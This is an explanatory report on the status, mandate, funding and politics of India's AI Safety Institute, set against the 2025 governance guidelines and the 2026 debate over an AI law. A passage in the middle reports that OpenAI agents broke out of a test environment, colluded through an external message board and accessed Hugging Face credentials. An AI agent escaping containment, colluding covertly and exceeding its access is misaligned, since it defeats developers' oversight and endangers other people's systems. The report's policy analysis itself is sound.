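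Even with cheap computing, the institute would still be short of people to design the tests, collect speech in a dozen languages, check the results and explain them to officials. These people need salaries for years at a time. The FutureSkills pillar could pay for some doctoral students, because the Mission plans to support 500 PhD and postdoctoral researchers in AI. But a permanent core team would need its own funding, and ₹4.1 crore a year, shared with the projects, is too little for a team that could test the most capable models.

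## What was its role in the 2026 summit, and what exists of it now?

When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the institute had a detailed set of duties but possibly no staff of its own. A government committee had set out those duties three months earlier in the India AI Governance Guidelines. It is unclear what the institute itself did at the summit, and as of October 2026 it seemed not to have been formally constituted yet.

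### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2025) presented them as a milestone on the way to the summit. Work on them began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee's draft drew more than 2,500 responses, and in July 2025 MeitY formed a second committee to write the final version, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

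Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the committee. Its members included Abhishek Singh, who then ran the IndiaAI Mission, and Amlan Mohanty, who had argued for an Indian safety institute in 2024. No member represented the institute. The closest was Kalika Bali, whom the Guidelines list as an adviser on safe and trusted AI at IndiaAI. The press release lists her as a researcher at Microsoft Research India, so she probably advised IndiaAI alongside other work.

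The committee proposed two new bodies to work with the institute. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair an AI Governance Group, where ministries and regulators would coordinate policy across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in the law and developments abroad. The institute would do the technical work, and existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance, would keep enforcing rules in their own sectors.

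The institute's suggested tasks are broad:

- testing AI systems and evaluating their risks
- drafting standards, metrics and testing methods with regulators
- giving the two new bodies risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on industry's compliance
- forecasting AI's effects on privacy, labour, competition and online safety
- promoting tools for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining a model's results
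- building tools for law enforcement with private partners
- training people in AI safety
- representing India in the international network of safety institutes

Testing is the most significant addition, because IndiaAI had not explicitly included it in the institute's mandate in May 2025. The committee also wanted the institute to be the "main body responsible" for guiding the safe development and use of AI in India, and to publish guidance on how existing laws apply to AI.

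It did not suggest giving the institute powers to match its duties. For instance, the institute would report on whether companies were complying but could not require them to give it information. The committee asked companies to publish reports on the risks of their systems and to share any sensitive parts confidentially with the relevant regulator. The institute would therefore depend on regulators to pass on the information it most needed.

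One of the committee's examples shows how these bodies might work together. Indian law bans the use of prenatal scans to determine a foetus's sex, because some families would abort girls. The committee worried that people could get around the ban by using AI models that analyse medical images. The institute could test whether such models reveal the sex, and the expert committee could explain the results to the governance group. The group could then propose an amendment to the law, which health authorities would enforce.

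The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Organisations could report harms without the threat of penalties, and the institute would help law enforcement agencies use the reports to assess risks to power grids, telecom networks and other critical infrastructure. The database would be a good source of evidence on harms in India if companies reported to it.

All this would be a lot of work for an institute with so little money. The committee recommended giving the institute "adequate resources" but did not suggest a sum.

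### Why the government preferred guidelines to a law

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, prosecutors can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in MeitY, said at the launch that the government was focused on using existing legislation wherever possible.

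The committee preferred to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. It hoped companies would adopt safeguards voluntarily in return for incentives, such as government certification or access to "sandboxes", where they can test products with some legal immunity. Regulators could then make the measures that worked compulsory. This order makes sense if harms develop slowly enough for regulators to learn from them.

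The committee also relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to stop companies from training models on personal data without consent, but that act was not yet in force. The committee wanted Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act, which was more than two decades old, because it was unclear how the act applied to systems that generate their own content.

In December 2025 the government defended the approach, saying that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). But the Guidelines are not binding, so a regulator would have to use some other law to stop a dangerous system, and it is not obvious who would do this in a sector without a strong regulator.

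The committee anticipated one problem fairly well when it warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, might collaborate covertly and cause a loss of control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, worked together through an external message board and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that the episode revived the Indian debate about binding rules.

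The committee's remedies for loss of control would not have helped much in that case. It recommended human review of critical decisions, audit trails and automatic cut-offs, especially in critical sectors. These measures suit an Indian bank or power company that uses AI, but they would not have applied to an American developer's test environment. An Indian company could also suffer such an attack without using the model.

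### The summit of February 2026

The summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February. More than 100 countries were taking part in its seven working groups, according to a Press Information Bureau background paper published the week before. Ravindran, who led the drafting of India's guidelines, also chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI.

The day before the summit opened, the government's Press Information Bureau published an explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which described the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", though MeitY had released them in November. MeitY's committee produced the Guidelines, which were India's main statement on AI safety going into the summit.

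Other organisations, such as Ravindran's working group and the international network, also carried out much of the remaining known safety activity around the summit. It is unclear whether the Indian institute held sessions, published anything or signed agreements with foreign institutes in its own name.

The institute would have had good reason to take part. The committee wanted it to represent India in the network, and the network was meeting in Delhi. Hosting the meeting would have been an easy way to start working with the members before India joined.

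### Conflicting accounts of the institute's status

Official descriptions of the institute have not moved steadily from plan to reality:

| Date | Source | Description of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | IndiaAI's call for partners | "Has been established" |
| November 2025 | *India AI Governance Guidelines* | "Recently established" |
| February 2026 | Press Information Bureau | One of the new institutions that the Guidelines recommend establishing |
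| March 2026 | Government description | At work |
| July 2026 | Government reply to Parliament | Expected to coordinate research |
| October 2026 | Sudeep Shrivastava, in Business Standard | Formal constitution still to come |

The Guidelines contain evidence for both views. Krishnan wrote in the foreword that the Mission "has instituted" the institute, and the committee's action plan includes setting up the other two bodies but not the institute. Yet the committee also recommended that the institute have a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and capacity building, which suggests it did not already have one.

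The February explainer is weaker evidence. Its opening summary groups the institute with the two proposed bodies, but it later repeats the recommendation to give the institute adequate resources, which reads as if the institute already existed. The summary may be carelessly worded.

Press reports disagree on whether the institute has been set up. Business Standard wrote in September 2026 that the government had established it. Two weeks later, IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) said the Guidelines "propose setting up" the institute. IANS may have taken that description from the government's summary.

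Shrivastava's remark deserves the most weight because he is both the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary in MeitY. But Business Standard paraphrased him, so the words "formal constitution" may be the reporter's. He had also been in the job for only four months, having started in June 2026 when the Mission changed its leadership, according to Webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Still, he was describing plans for more safety projects once the institute was in place, and he presumably knew whether it already was.

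These accounts can be reconciled. The government has probably created the institute as a programme within the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, with a mandate and a call for partners, but has not yet given it a formal order, a governing structure or permanent staff. An official could then call it established and also say that it will be formally constituted later.

The lack of a known director fits this explanation. In June 2026, the Mission announced its new chief executive, Saurabh Vijay, the head of the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. The government does not appear to have announced a director for the institute.

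### What has taken shape around it

Other bodies have started related work. In April 2026 the government formed an inter-ministerial AI Governance and Economic Group, which looks like its version of the committee's governance group, with economic questions added. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, has been testing frontier models, the most capable available. It has also sought access to Mythos, a model whose use Anthropic tightly restricts.

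CERT-In is a sensible choice for this because it already handles reports of security incidents, and the committee wanted the government to use its reporting system to track weaknesses in AI systems. A foreign developer might also find it easier to share a sensitive model with an established security agency than with an institute whose legal status is unclear.

Cybersecurity is only part of AI safety, and CERT-In is not an obvious body to test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Tamil or treats people differently by caste. If CERT-In becomes the main Indian contact for foreign developers, the institute may concentrate on languages, bias and standards. Its funded projects would have prepared it fairly well for that, though it would then look even less like the UK's institute.

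### Criticism and replies

Mayank Vatsa complained at the same October conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. He added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Without Indian ones, developers can get good safety scores without showing that their models are safe for Indian users.

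The government is paying for a benchmark in the project on gender bias in agriculture. This only partly answers Vatsa's criticism, which was about finished benchmarks. Even when this one is ready, it will cover one kind of bias in one sector, and the institute would need many more to do the job the committee gave it.

A few days earlier, on 1 October, Hindustan Times had published the opinion article urging India to get its own safety institute, twenty months after Vaishnaw announced one. The article warned that other countries would otherwise define what AI safety means for the developing world, and India would have to accept their definitions.

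Shrivastava similarly told the conference that India and other countries must take part in the consultations that produce AI safety rules, and not leave them to the United States and China. The two countries had agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. He also said that Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face showed a dire need for regulation and guardrails.

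India's size and market give it some claim to a place in these talks even without the institute. But its officials could contribute much more if they had their own test results. The institute is supposed to produce those results, so delays in setting it up weaken Shrivastava's case.

Industry specialists disagree about how much regulation India needs. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard in September that he wanted an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI, with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. In his view, an industry body without such authority would be little more than a coordination forum.

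Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, said India mostly uses models developed elsewhere, so a blanket law could burden startups and others that build on them. He would make rules binding where organisations use AI for decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or public services, and keep them voluntary for model developers. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier model or if a system in India caused systemic harm.

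They disagree largely about where the danger lies. Rules on use are enough if the main harms are unfair loans and bad hiring decisions, which happen in India, where regulators can investigate them. Such rules are less adequate if a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack suggests. A domestic law could not easily prevent that either, since the leading developers are abroad, but India could require testing before a model is sold there.

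Both men want more independent testing. Padmanabhuni said that tests should cover Indian languages, accents, castes and religions, and that India needs them even if it never builds a frontier model. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), Ravindran and Jayat Joshi blame the rogue behaviour of AI agents on unchecked training runs and argue that India also needs tiered rules on access. Less than a year earlier, Ravindran's committee had relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

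### The delayed consultation paper

The government has also changed its position on a separate AI law. In early July 2026, eight months after the Guidelines launched, Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He said existing rules had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but an additional law might now be necessary. He said MeitY could prepare a draft, but he would not predict when a law would come out.

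The consultation paper Vaishnaw promised on 8 October was to cover skills and the effects of AI on people as well as safety. On 23 October he said the risks now warranted a law and that consultations would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The paper had still not appeared on 6 December. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to advances in AI models. This is a plausible reason for some delay, since the ministry would not want to consult the public on an outdated paper. But developers will keep releasing new models, so MeitY could give the same reason again in six months.

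It is not known whether the paper will give the institute a role. The government could keep it as an adviser and leave enforcement to sectoral regulators, as the Guidelines recommend. A law could also change the institute greatly, either by letting it request access to models before their release in India or by requiring regulators to consider its test results.

A law could also settle the institute's status by establishing it and giving it a separate budget, but it might still not become active quickly. For example, Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, and the board meant to enforce it spent nothing in 2024–25.
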